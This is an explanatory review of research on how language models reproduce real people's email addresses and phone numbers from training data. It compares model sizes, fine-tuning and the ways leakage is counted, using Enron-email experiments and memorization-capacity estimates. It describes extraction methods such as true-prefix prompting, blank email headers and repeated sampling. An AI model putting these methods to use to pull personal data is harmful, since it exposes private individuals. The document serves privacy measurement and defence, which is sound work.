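# Model size, fine-tuning and the personal data that language models reproduce

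## What does it mean for a language model to reproduce personal data, and how is it counted?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and some of that writing contains the names, email addresses and phone numbers of real people. The trained model occasionally outputs one of these details to someone who has no connection with the person it belongs to. Anyone choosing a model may want to know whether bigger models leak more of these details than smaller ones. A hospital or law firm that plans to train a model further on its own records also wants to know whether the extra training adds more leakage to a small model or a big one. Researchers have reached conflicting answers, especially on the extra training, and have not all counted the same thing.

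### Models, training and fine-tuning

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process for generating them. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 1). A decoding scheme converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces a phone number the same way, a few characters at a time.

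The scores depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the developer sets through training. A model's size usually means its parameter count. Most of the models in the experiments on personal data have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. In training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable.

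Pretraining is the first and longest round of training, on a broad collection of text. Developers often pretrain several sizes of one design on largely the same data to produce a model family. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Pythia, an openly released family. The models range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, share a design and were trained on the same data in the same order. If the largest leaks more than the smallest, size is the obvious explanation. Comparisons between models from different developers are much weaker evidence about the effect of size, because those models differ in many other ways.

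Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The base model is that model as it stood beforehand. The dataset often consists of instructions paired with good responses, and Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, write the quantity that such training minimises as

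$$L(\theta) = -\log f_\theta(r \mid c, i)$$

Here *i* is the instruction, *c* any earlier conversation or background material, *r* the response and θ the parameters; *f* is the probability that the model gives to the response. Minimising *L* makes the desired response more probable, so the model is trained directly to produce any phone number in that response, while a phone number that appears only in the instruction affects the parameters indirectly.

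Whoever runs the fine-tuning also chooses which parameters may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains small matrices added alongside the existing ones. A setting called the rank determines their size. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen model at reduced precision to save memory. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues applied QLoRA to a Llama model of about one billion parameters in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They trained 5.6 million parameters at rank 8 and 45.1 million at rank 64, which is still less than a twentieth of the model's size. Full fine-tuning updates far more parameters, so a leakage result from one method may not hold for the other.

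### Personal identifiers, memorization and inference

Official definitions of personal data are broad. *Personally Identifiable Information*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers anything that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity", as well as medical, financial or employment information that someone could link to that individual. European law is at least as broad. The General Data Protection Regulation, as quoted in *What is personal data?* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

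Experimenters need something a program can search for, so they focus on personal identifiers, which are pieces of text that point to a particular person, such as a name, email address, phone number or date of birth. Furukawa and Oprea distinguish direct identifiers, such as a passport number, which single out one person, from indirect identifiers, such as a date of birth, which may do so only when combined with other facts. Searching for identifiers misses a good deal of information that the law protects, such as a man's whole medical history if the model outputs it without his name.

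A language model has memorized a piece of training text if it retains that text in a form it can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues describe memorization as an encoding in the weights that gives particular training sequences a very high probability. The model does not contain a file of addresses, and researchers detect memorization by getting it to output those sequences. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats output that matches known training text as widely accepted evidence of memorization, because memorization is the simplest explanation for the match.

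A match is convincing evidence that a model retained a passage of fifty tokens. Identifiers are much shorter, and many follow a pattern. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a model could produce a real employee's email address just by joining a first name and a surname in the company's usual format. The address is exposed either way, but the match is then poor evidence that the model retained it.

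A model can also reveal something about a person who appears nowhere in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) reported that models of that time could infer traits such as location, income and sex from the posts of real Reddit users. The first guess was correct in up to 85% of cases, and one of the top three was correct in up to 95%. The model draws these inferences from text in the prompt, so deleting a person's records from the training data would not prevent them, and a test for memorized identifiers would not detect them. Inferring a trait and reproducing a stored detail are different risks, and findings about one do not carry over to the other.

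### The true-prefix test

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Please return the form to Ada Quill" (she is fictitious). A researcher who has the document can give a model everything up to the word "to" and see what follows. This is the true-prefix test. In the version that Szep and colleagues use, *c* is the text that stood immediately before an identifier in the training data, and *s* is the identifier itself, *N* tokens long. The identifier is extractable if

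$$s = \underset{s' :\, |s'| = N}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

In words: of all possible continuations *N* tokens long, the true identifier is the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix and the tokens already in place:

$$f_\theta(s \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} f_\theta(s_t \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

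Researchers cannot check every possible continuation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion continuations of just three tokens. They usually use greedy decoding instead, which takes the most probable token at each step. Greedy decoding takes little compute and gives the same output every time, but it only approximates the formula, because the most probable first token does not always begin the most probable continuation. In an example from Furukawa and Oprea, a model may assign "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3" but assign the complete date "12/31" a higher probability than "12/11".

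*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one such failure in a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token training passage. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output left the original there and never returned to it. Yet the model gave the full training passage a higher probability than the greedy output. When the researchers instead drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, in proportion to its probability, the chance of generating the entire passage in one attempt was 16.2%.

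A user can ask more than once. If a single sampled attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For the passage above, this comes to 65% after six attempts and more than 99% after 32, the number of samples Szep and colleagues drew for each prefix. An identifier with a 1% chance per attempt would appear at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time, though greedy decoding would probably miss it. Leakage figures from repeated sampling and greedy decoding are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Hayes and colleagues argue that one success can be enough, because an attacker can often confirm a phone or card number by other means.

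### Prompts without the training text, and tests aimed at one person

The true-prefix test requires the training text, which an outsider usually does not have. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore distinguishes discoverable memorization, which is what a model outputs when prompted with real training text, from extractable memorization, which is what an outsider can retrieve without that text. It also notes a common assumption that the discoverable amount is an upper bound on what anyone could extract.

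Sampling a model without training text in the prompt can recover memorized passages that prompting with true prefixes misses, so the prefix method does not give a strict upper bound on what can be extracted. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) compared the two methods on a model with six billion parameters. Simple sampling recovered 35% of the passages that earlier work had found with true prefixes. It also found a further 11% of memorized sequences that the true prefixes had missed.

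The outsider can use almost any text as a prompt. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) prompted models with 25,000 different ten-token snippets of web text and counted an email address as extracted if it appeared in both the training data and at least one output. In one of their tests, Makhlouf and colleagues used only a blank email header as the prompt.

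Both of these tests are untargeted, meaning that anybody's address counts. In a targeted test, the researcher starts from a particular person, and only that person's address or birth date counts. Furukawa and Oprea ran targeted tests and reported recall at *k*, the share of targets whose correct identifier is among the model's *k* best or sampled answers, for *k* = 5, 25 and 50.

Allowing fifty answers makes some kinds of identifier easy to guess. A list of fifty American cities will contain many people's home towns even if the model retained nothing about them. Furukawa and Oprea excluded New York and Los Angeles from their city results because the base model produced those two cities for nearly every prompt.

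### Why the Enron emails appear so often

Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated it and made its employees' emails public. Klimt and Yang, in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users in the raw collection. The Library of Congress' catalogue record *Enron email dataset* (2015) describes a smaller version, with about half a million messages from about 150 users, most of them senior managers. This version has no attachments, and its curators deleted some messages at the request of the employees affected. The publisher EDRM no longer provides two of its own versions because personal information remained in them, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*.

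The Enron emails are useful for research on leakage because they contain the working addresses and phone numbers of real people and are part of the Pile, a public collection of text that developers used to train Pythia and several other open models. A researcher can therefore check whether a detail in a model's output was in its training data. Makhlouf and colleagues built a checklist of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both the original emails and the Pile's processed copy. They describe Enron as the only public corpus that is rich in real personal details and is also part of a known training set.

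According to the Library of Congress record, the curators of the Enron corpus rewrote invalid addresses in the form user@enron.com where they could. Some addresses in the corpus may therefore be products of the cleaning, and the regular format makes it easier for a model to match an address by accident. Furukawa and Oprea also object to fine-tuning experiments on public data of this kind because the base model may have seen the same details in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning might only make them easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues, who inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia text for fine-tuning, first ran the same prompts on the base models and made sure that no address came out. This rules out leakage that the prompts could trigger before fine-tuning, but the base models may still have memorized addresses that these prompts did not extract.

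### One set of outputs, four counts

An invented example shows how much the result depends on how reproduced names are counted. A choir has eight letters on its public website, each naming a member to contact about tickets. The secretary, Ada Quill, is the contact in four of them, and Tom Brindle, Wen Halloway, Ines Corrado and Odile Fenn are the contacts in one each. The letters were in the pretraining data of a small and a large model from the same family, and the choir fine-tunes both on the same letters. Before and after fine-tuning, a tester gives each model the text that precedes the name in each letter and uses greedy decoding. The table gives surnames only, and two of them, Larrow and Dessing, do not occur anywhere in the training data.

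| Letter | Correct name | Small, base | Small, fine-tuned | Large, base | Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quill | Quill | Quill | Quill | Quill |
| 2 | Quill | Larrow | Quill | Larrow | Halloway |
| 3 | Quill | Larrow | Quill | Dessing | Larrow |
| 4 | Quill | Dessing | Quill | Fenn | Dessing |
| 5 | Brindle | Larrow | Quill | Brindle | Brindle |
| 6 | Halloway | Larrow | Quill | Larrow | Corrado |
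| 7 | Corrado | Dessing | Brindle | Dessing | Fenn |
| 8 | Fenn | Larrow | Larrow | Larrow | Fenn |

The total count is the number of correct outputs, and the distinct count is the number of different identifiers among them. After fine-tuning, the small model has a total count of 4, from letters 1 to 4, and a distinct count of 1, because all four outputs are Ada Quill.

The cross-memorization count accepts any identifier of the right kind from the dataset, whichever letter it belongs to. By that standard letters 5, 6 and 7 count as well, and the figure is 7. A verified value is an output identifier that the tester has confirmed to occur in the training data, and Makhlouf and colleagues count each such value once, however often it appears. The verified count here is 2, for Quill and Brindle. (In this small case it equals the number of different names within the cross-memorization count, because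 the checklist and the fine-tuning dataset are the same eight letters. With a checklist drawn from a much larger body of training text, the two can differ.)

The fine-tuning gain is a model's figure after fine-tuning minus its figure before. This is the absolute gain, and the relative gain is that difference divided by the figure before fine-tuning.

| Count | Small: before → after | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Large: before → after | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
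|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 → 4 | +3 | +300% | 2 → 3 | +1 | +50% |
| Distinct | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0% | 2 → 3 | +1 | +50% |
| Cross-memorization | 1 → 7 | +6 | +600% | 3 → 6 | +3 | +100% |
| Verified | 1 → 2 | +1 | +100% | 3 → 5 | +2 | +67% |

After fine-tuning, the small model leaks more by the total and cross-memorization counts, and the large model leaks more by the distinct and verified counts. The gains follow the same pattern except in the last row, where the large model has the bigger absolute gain and the small model has the bigger relative gain. A researcher could therefore use these outputs, with correct arithmetic, to name either model as the one that fine-tuning makes leakier.

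Different counts suit different purposes. The distinct and verified counts are better for measuring how many people a model exposes, since Ada Quill's fourth appearance exposes nobody new. The total count is closer to how often a user would run into a leak. The total and distinct counts can differ widely. In one test of a fine-tuned model on hospital records, Szep and colleagues saw correct outputs rise from 25 to 91 while the number of different names stayed at 15. The cross-memorization count includes names that surface in the wrong place, which a strict test would miss, but it also gives a high score to a model that attaches one frequent name to everything. An unverified count of name-like or address-like strings would have included Larrow and Dessing. In one test by Makhlouf and colleagues, a model output an average of 1,632 different address-like strings per run, and only 27 of them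 matched the Enron checklist, though some of the rest may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile.

Relative gains can mislead when the starting figure is small. The small model's +100% in the last row is one extra name, and a relative gain from zero is undefined. Makhlouf and colleagues declined to calculate a ratio for a model that had leaked about one real address per run. Absolute gains are limited by how many names there are to reproduce. The letters contain five names, and the large model already output three of them before fine-tuning, so its verified count could rise by at most two. Neither kind of gain shows the level of leakage. For example, a model that output fifty people's names before fine-tuning and fifty afterwards has a gain of zero.

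## Do larger pretrained models reproduce more real personal data?

The effect of size is easiest to study in pretrained models because fine-tuning complicates the comparison. Within a model family, larger models usually reproduce more real email addresses, although in one test the number stopped rising at about three billion parameters. They also tend to reproduce more real phone numbers, but small samples have made this trend harder to see. There is very little evidence on contact details for models above ten billion parameters, which researchers have mostly tested for facts about people or ordinary text instead.

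### Early results on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Some of the earliest evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which have up to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers inspected 1,800 candidate outputs by hand and found memorized text in 604. Of these, 46 named individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. To compare model sizes, the researchers used web links instead of personal details. One training document listed links to Reddit discussions, each a different number of times, and every link contained a six-character code that a model was very unlikely to guess. In 10,000 attempts per model, the largest model produced every link that appeared at least 33 times. A model with 345 million parameters produced about half of those links, and the smallest, with 117 million, produced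 none.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on general text. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of about 500,000 sequences from the Pile and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models had between 125 million and six billion parameters (the researchers counted the largest, GPT-J-6B, as part of the GPT-Neo family). Each tenfold increase in size added about 19 percentage points to the share of sequences reproduced. As a control, the researchers tested GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. These reproduced only about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the share did not grow with model size.

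The 19-point figure comes from a sample in which the researchers deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the Pile. The effect of model size was much weaker in a random sample. With very long prompts, the 125-million-parameter model reproduced 4% of passages and the six-billion-parameter model, with 48 times as many parameters, reproduced 7%.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT models, whose deduplicated training data overlapped with the Pile. Larger models again reproduced more text, but the amounts were far lower. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The size trend within one model family therefore tells us little about how much training data another family will reproduce.

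Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 email addresses from the Enron emails, leaving out the company's own because those follow an obvious pattern. Given the 200 tokens that preceded each address, the models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters correctly produced 36, 179 and 285 addresses, or 1.1%, 5.5% and 8.8%. Most of the correct addresses had a standard form, such as a first name and surname joined by a dot. The number of correct addresses without a standard form also rose with model size, from 1 to 20 to 42.

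The models did far worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. With three of the four wordings, no model got more than one address right. The fourth wording imitated the header of a quoted email and produced 7, 16 and 40 correct addresses, in order of model size. Adding the part of the address after the @ sign raised the scores sharply, but they no longer rose consistently with size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got 536 addresses right and the larger one got 381. Guessing addresses with a simple naming rule produced 510 correct answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models memorized addresses but were poor at connecting them with their owners, and that the risk to any particular person was therefore low.

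That conclusion is based on models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. Since 2022, researchers have checked outputs against long lists of identifiers from the training data, tried prompts that contain no training text, and tested newer model families.

### Seven models and the Enron checklist

Makhlouf and colleagues compared seven models whose developers had all used the Pile: four from Pythia, two from GPT-Neo, and GPT-J-6B. They counted verified values against their Enron checklist. Each run consisted of 5,000 prompts in one of three styles:

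- The blank-header prompts were four email headers with every field empty.
- The targeted prompts were 813 sentences that lead up to a contact detail, such as an offer of support ending in "please send an email to".
- The opening-words prompts were the first twelve words of real Enron emails that contained an identifier on the checklist. (This differs from the true-prefix test, because the words open the email and need not stand next to the identifier, and any identifier on the checklist counts.)

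Each model generated up to 256 tokens per prompt, sampling each token from the 40 most probable. The researchers ran each combination of model and prompt style three times with different random seeds, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs. The table gives the average number of verified values per run, with the half-width of a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Emails, blank header | Emails, targeted | Emails, opening words | Phones, blank header | Phones, targeted | Phones, opening words |
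|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 ± 4 | 0 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 3 ± 6 | 3 ± 1 | 7 ± 7 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7 ± 6 | 0 ± 1 | 15 ± 15 | 11 ± 4 | 3 ± 3 | 5 ± 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 ± 5 | 0 ± 0 | 14 ± 14 | 15 ± 14 | 1 ± 4 | 12 ± 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 88 ± 17 | 3 ± 6 | 75 ± 5 | 45 ± 30 | 7 ± 3 | 35 ± 7 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 172 ± 22 | 27 ± 9 | 163 ± 24 | 58 ± 8 | 15 ± 10 | 58 ± 23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 263 ± 45 | 18 ± 5 | 184 ± 59 | 90 ± 36 | 22 ± 4 | 74 ± 25 |
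| GPT-J-6B | 374 ± 75 | 114 ± 16 | 413 ± 44 | 76 ± 17 | 59 ± 4 | 180 ± 23 |

The four Pythia models give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in size. GPT-J-6B belongs to another family, and models of similar size from different families leak different amounts. Under the blank header, the Pythia models produced 1, 6, 88 and 263 real email addresses per run, from smallest to largest. GPT-J-6B produced 374, and it also produced the most real email addresses with the other two prompt styles. The share of address-like text that was real also grew with model size, so the increase was not only due to larger models writing more of it.

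Prompting with real training text gave little advantage in extracting email addresses. GPT-J-6B produced 413 addresses when prompted with the opening words of training text and 374 when prompted with blank email headers, and the two larger Pythia models produced more with the blank headers. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that a blank header works because it looks like the start of the emails in the training data. Someone who knows only what an email looks like can therefore extract hundreds of real addresses from a model of this kind.

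The phone number counts are noisier. With the blank header, they rose from 3 to 90 within Pythia, but GPT-J-6B produced only 76. The intervals for GPT-J-6B and Pythia-1.4B overlap, so this is weak evidence that the larger model leaks less. With opening words, GPT-J-6B produced clearly more numbers than Pythia-1.4B, 180 compared with 74.

### How steep is the rise?

A log-log slope expresses how fast leakage grows relative to size. If *V* is the number of verified values and *N* the parameter count, the slope between two models is

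$$\beta = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

A slope of 1 means that doubling the parameters doubles the count, and a slope of 0 means that size makes no difference. For email addresses under the blank header, the slope from Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(263/6)}{\ln(1400/160)} \approx 1.7$$

At that rate, each doubling of size more than triples the number of real addresses. Pythia-70M is a poor starting point, though, because its count is too close to zero. From Pythia-1.4B to GPT-J-6B, the slope is only about 0.24, or 18% more addresses per doubling.

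These two slopes don't establish a general change in the growth rate at 1.4 billion parameters. The second step changes the model family as well as the size. The first step starts from a count of 6 ± 5, and taking opposite ends of the two models' intervals gives a slope between about 1.4 and 2.6. Growth also slows within Pythia, where the slope is 2.9 from 160 to 410 million parameters and 0.9 from 410 million to 1.4 billion, so the change of family may not fully explain the flattening.

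The email slope also depends on the prompt. Between Pythia-1.4B and GPT-J-6B, it is about 0.6 with opening words and 1.3 with targeted sentences. One possible reason for the low figure under the blank header is that all 5,000 prompts are copies of the same four texts. A model may keep producing the same frequent addresses, and a distinct count includes each address only once.

The experiment is also limited to one company's emails and seven models that are small and old by 2026 standards. The checklist covers only that company, so the figures are lower bounds. With only three seeds per combination, the intervals are wide, and some extend below zero. Noise could explain many of the smaller differences in the table, but the rise in email addresses across the Pythia models is far too large to be noise.

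### Tests that supply the preceding text

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) extended the Pythia comparison to 6.9 billion parameters. They manually checked detections from across the Pile and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on a network). They then ran a true-prefix test with up to 80 tokens of preceding text and greedy decoding.

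| Pythia model | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers without +1 | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410M | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1B | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8B | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9B | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The share of email and IP addresses that the models reproduce rises steadily up to 2.8 billion parameters and then levels off. A change of model family cannot explain the flattening here, but the sample is small. The percentages imply 214 email addresses, of which the two largest models each reproduced 42. A real improvement of a percentage point or two would add only a few addresses and could easily go undetected.

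Subramani and colleagues found no relation between model size and exact reproduction of phone numbers, and suggest that such numbers may be hard to memorize. Their percentages imply a sample of 61 numbers without the country code and 81 with it, and no model reproduced more than four in either group, so the data can hardly settle the matter. Partial matches were more common. For numbers without a country code, the largest model gave the correct area code about 20% of the time but the full number only 3% of the time.

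In a much larger sample, larger models did reproduce more phone numbers. Nazare, Profico and colleagues took identifiers from the part of the Pile that comes from ordinary web pages and gave each model the 200 tokens before each one (*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, 2026). The table shows how many identifiers each model completed correctly from the original English text.

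| Model | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) | Twitter handles (of 9,005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 267 | 138 | 505 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 442 | 256 | 694 |
| GPT-J 6B | 726 | 495 | 1,020 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 167 | 161 | 340 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 388 | 548 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 242 | 197 | 468 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 285 | 591 |

In every family, the larger model reproduced more of all three kinds of identifier. Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are considerably newer than Pythia and GPT-Neo. Neither company has disclosed its models' training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that it included these web pages, and some correct answers may be guesses. Guessing is less of a concern for phone numbers, because their last digits are hard to infer from context.

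The researchers also translated the prompts into French, Italian, Spanish and German, which removes the exact wording that a model could have seen. The models reproduced fewer identifiers, but larger models still generally reproduced more than smaller ones. If GPT-J counts as the next size after GPT-Neo 2.7B, the three kinds of identifier and four languages give 48 comparisons between one model and the next size up. The larger model reproduced more identifiers in 47 of them and tied in the other. These comparisons reuse the same identifiers and models, so they are not independent, but their consistency makes it unlikely that the English result depends on a particular wording.

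The slope is gentler in the true-prefix tests than in the blank-header experiment. For email addresses, it is about 0.7 in the GPT-Neo test by Huang and colleagues, 0.6 between the two Llama models and 0.4 between the two Qwen models, which means that doubling the parameters adds roughly 30% to 60% more addresses. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B were tested both ways, and the slope between them is 1.7 in the blank-header experiment and 0.9 in the true-prefix test by Subramani and colleagues. The larger model reproduces more personal data in both, but how much size appears to matter depends heavily on how researchers prompt and count.

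The absolute rates in all of these true-prefix tests are probably too low because the tests allow only one answer per prompt. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) found that repeated and varied queries can raise extraction from a pretrained model up to fivefold. If that increase differs between large and small models, single-answer tests would also mismeasure the effect of size.

### Models with more than ten billion parameters

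A clean test on larger models needs a model family with several sizes, public training data, and real identifiers left in that data. Few families meet all these conditions. Pythia stops at 12 billion parameters. OLMo, another open family, goes up to 32 billion, but Subramani and colleagues point out that its developers filtered and anonymized personal information in the training corpus. Researchers studying larger models have therefore measured related things instead.

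Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested models on biographical facts about 200 people from Wikidata, a public database. Half were well known and half had little presence on the web. The facts were each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, and Staufer phrased each one in eleven ways. A phrasing counted as a success if the model ranked a true value above 100 false ones, after an adjustment for what it would predict about anybody or about someone with a similar name. The results for the lesser-known people are more relevant to privacy.

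| Model | Successful phrasings | People with no success (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.5% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.3% | 9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.9% | 46 |

The score rose with size in Qwen3 but fell in Llama 3.1 and at the top of Pythia's size range. The Qwen models differ in design as well as size, and the larger one uses only about three billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The two Mistral models belong to different generations, and Staufer suspects that the developers of the larger one filtered or deduplicated its data. He also found that when the true value ranked first, its margin over the others generally grew with model size. Larger models may thus store some facts more strongly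 without storing more of them. These findings concern facts such as a person's occupation, which appear in many wordings across the web, and may not apply to a phone number, which must be reproduced exactly.

Studies of general text also disagree on how memorization changes with model size. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorization rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size in families that include OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters memorized less than the others, but the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion barely differed. In Llama 3.1, only the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, could reproduce a noticeable share of Wikipedia pages without further training, according to *Democratizing AI* (2025).

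Google's researchers looked for personal information only in model output that they had already classed as memorized. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports lower-severity personal information in 0.00026% of memorized data. The Gemma 3 researchers found none at any size, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same for the Gemini 2 models. These low rates of leakage are encouraging, but a rate of zero at every size cannot show whether size matters. The searches would also have missed a real email address in the middle of otherwise new text, which Makhlouf and colleagues would have counted.

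The only test of whether very large models reproduce contact details compares models from unrelated families. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked three chat models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, leaving out any address that followed from the person's name by a common rule. Before any further training by the researchers, recall at 10 was 0.5% (1 person) for Qwen3-8B, 5% (10 people) for Qwen3.5-397B and 15.5% (31 people) for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for any Enron addresses, the models listed 0, 5 and 50 real ones, respectively.

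The order matches size, but the models also differ in design and training data, as Zhang and Mireshghallah acknowledge. Refusal rates differ too. Qwen3-8B refused 86% of the requests for a named person's address, against 13% and 9% for the two larger models, so part of its low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of memorized addresses. The DeepSeek result still matters for anyone relying on the reassuring conclusion of 2022, because it shows that a current model, given little more than a name and allowed several attempts, produced the hard-to-guess addresses of nearly one person in six.

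## Why would more parameters mean more remembered details, and what matters besides size?

Larger models might reproduce more personal data for three reasons: they have more room to store it, they memorize text after fewer exposures, and they forget less of it as training continues. Each would explain the trend seen in pretrained models, but they have different implications for fine-tuning. If storage were the limit, only a small model would run out of room for a company's customer records. If learning speed matters more, the gap between small and large models depends on how many times they are trained on the records, and enough passes could close it. For small fine-tuning datasets, the evidence favours learning speed. In pretraining, the number of times a detail occurs and the amount of other text around it also matter a great deal.

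### How much a parameter can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity with random strings. Random text has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, and therefore contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. For *n* strings of *S* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, the amount memorized is

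$$\text{mem} = nS\log_2 V - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(-\log_2 f_\theta(x_i)\right)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write out the dataset without the model. The second is the number needed with the model's help, because a string to which the model assigns probability *p* can be compressed to about −log₂ *p* bits. The difference is how much information the model has stored.

Models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the parameter count. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers.

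Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested something closer to personal data by training models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They counted only the bits in the facts, not the wording. Models with up to half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it occurred 100 times. Depth and width made little difference. Converting the trained models to 8-bit numbers did not noticeably reduce capacity, but converting them to 4-bit numbers reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

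*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises estimates of model capacity as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers memorizing random labels. Capacity thus depends on the material and the training, but even the lowest figure implies enough capacity to memorize most small datasets.

### Fifty thousand customers, in bits

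Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on the records of 50,000 customers. Each record has a name, a ten-digit phone number and the same biographical facts that Allen-Zhu and Li used. They drew names from 160 million possible combinations, so a name takes log₂(160,000,000) ≈ 27.3 bits. The other facts take 47.6 bits, and a random ten-digit number takes log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2 bits. The total is

$$50{,}000 \times (27.3 + 47.6 + 33.2) \approx 5.4 \text{ million bits}$$

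or about 0.7 megabytes. Real records would usually need less, because some names are much more common than others. The table compares this total with the estimated capacity of two models.

| Basis of the capacity estimate | Bits per parameter | Share of a 1-billion-parameter model | Share of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, 16-bit training | 3.51 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
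| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 0.54% | 0.07% |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.69% | 0.09% |
| Biographies, converted to 4-bit numbers | 0.7 | 0.77% | 0.10% |

The customers' details would take up less than 1% of the smaller model's capacity on every estimate. Even the full text of the records would fit. If each record has 500 tokens and each token takes 15 bits, the most that a vocabulary of 32,000 allows, the dataset contains 375 million bits, which is 19% of the smaller model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. The experiments behind these estimates used models much smaller than 8 billion parameters, but the extrapolation would have to be badly wrong for the data not to fit. Capacity is therefore very unlikely to explain why a small model leaks less than a large one after full fine-tuning on a dataset of this size.

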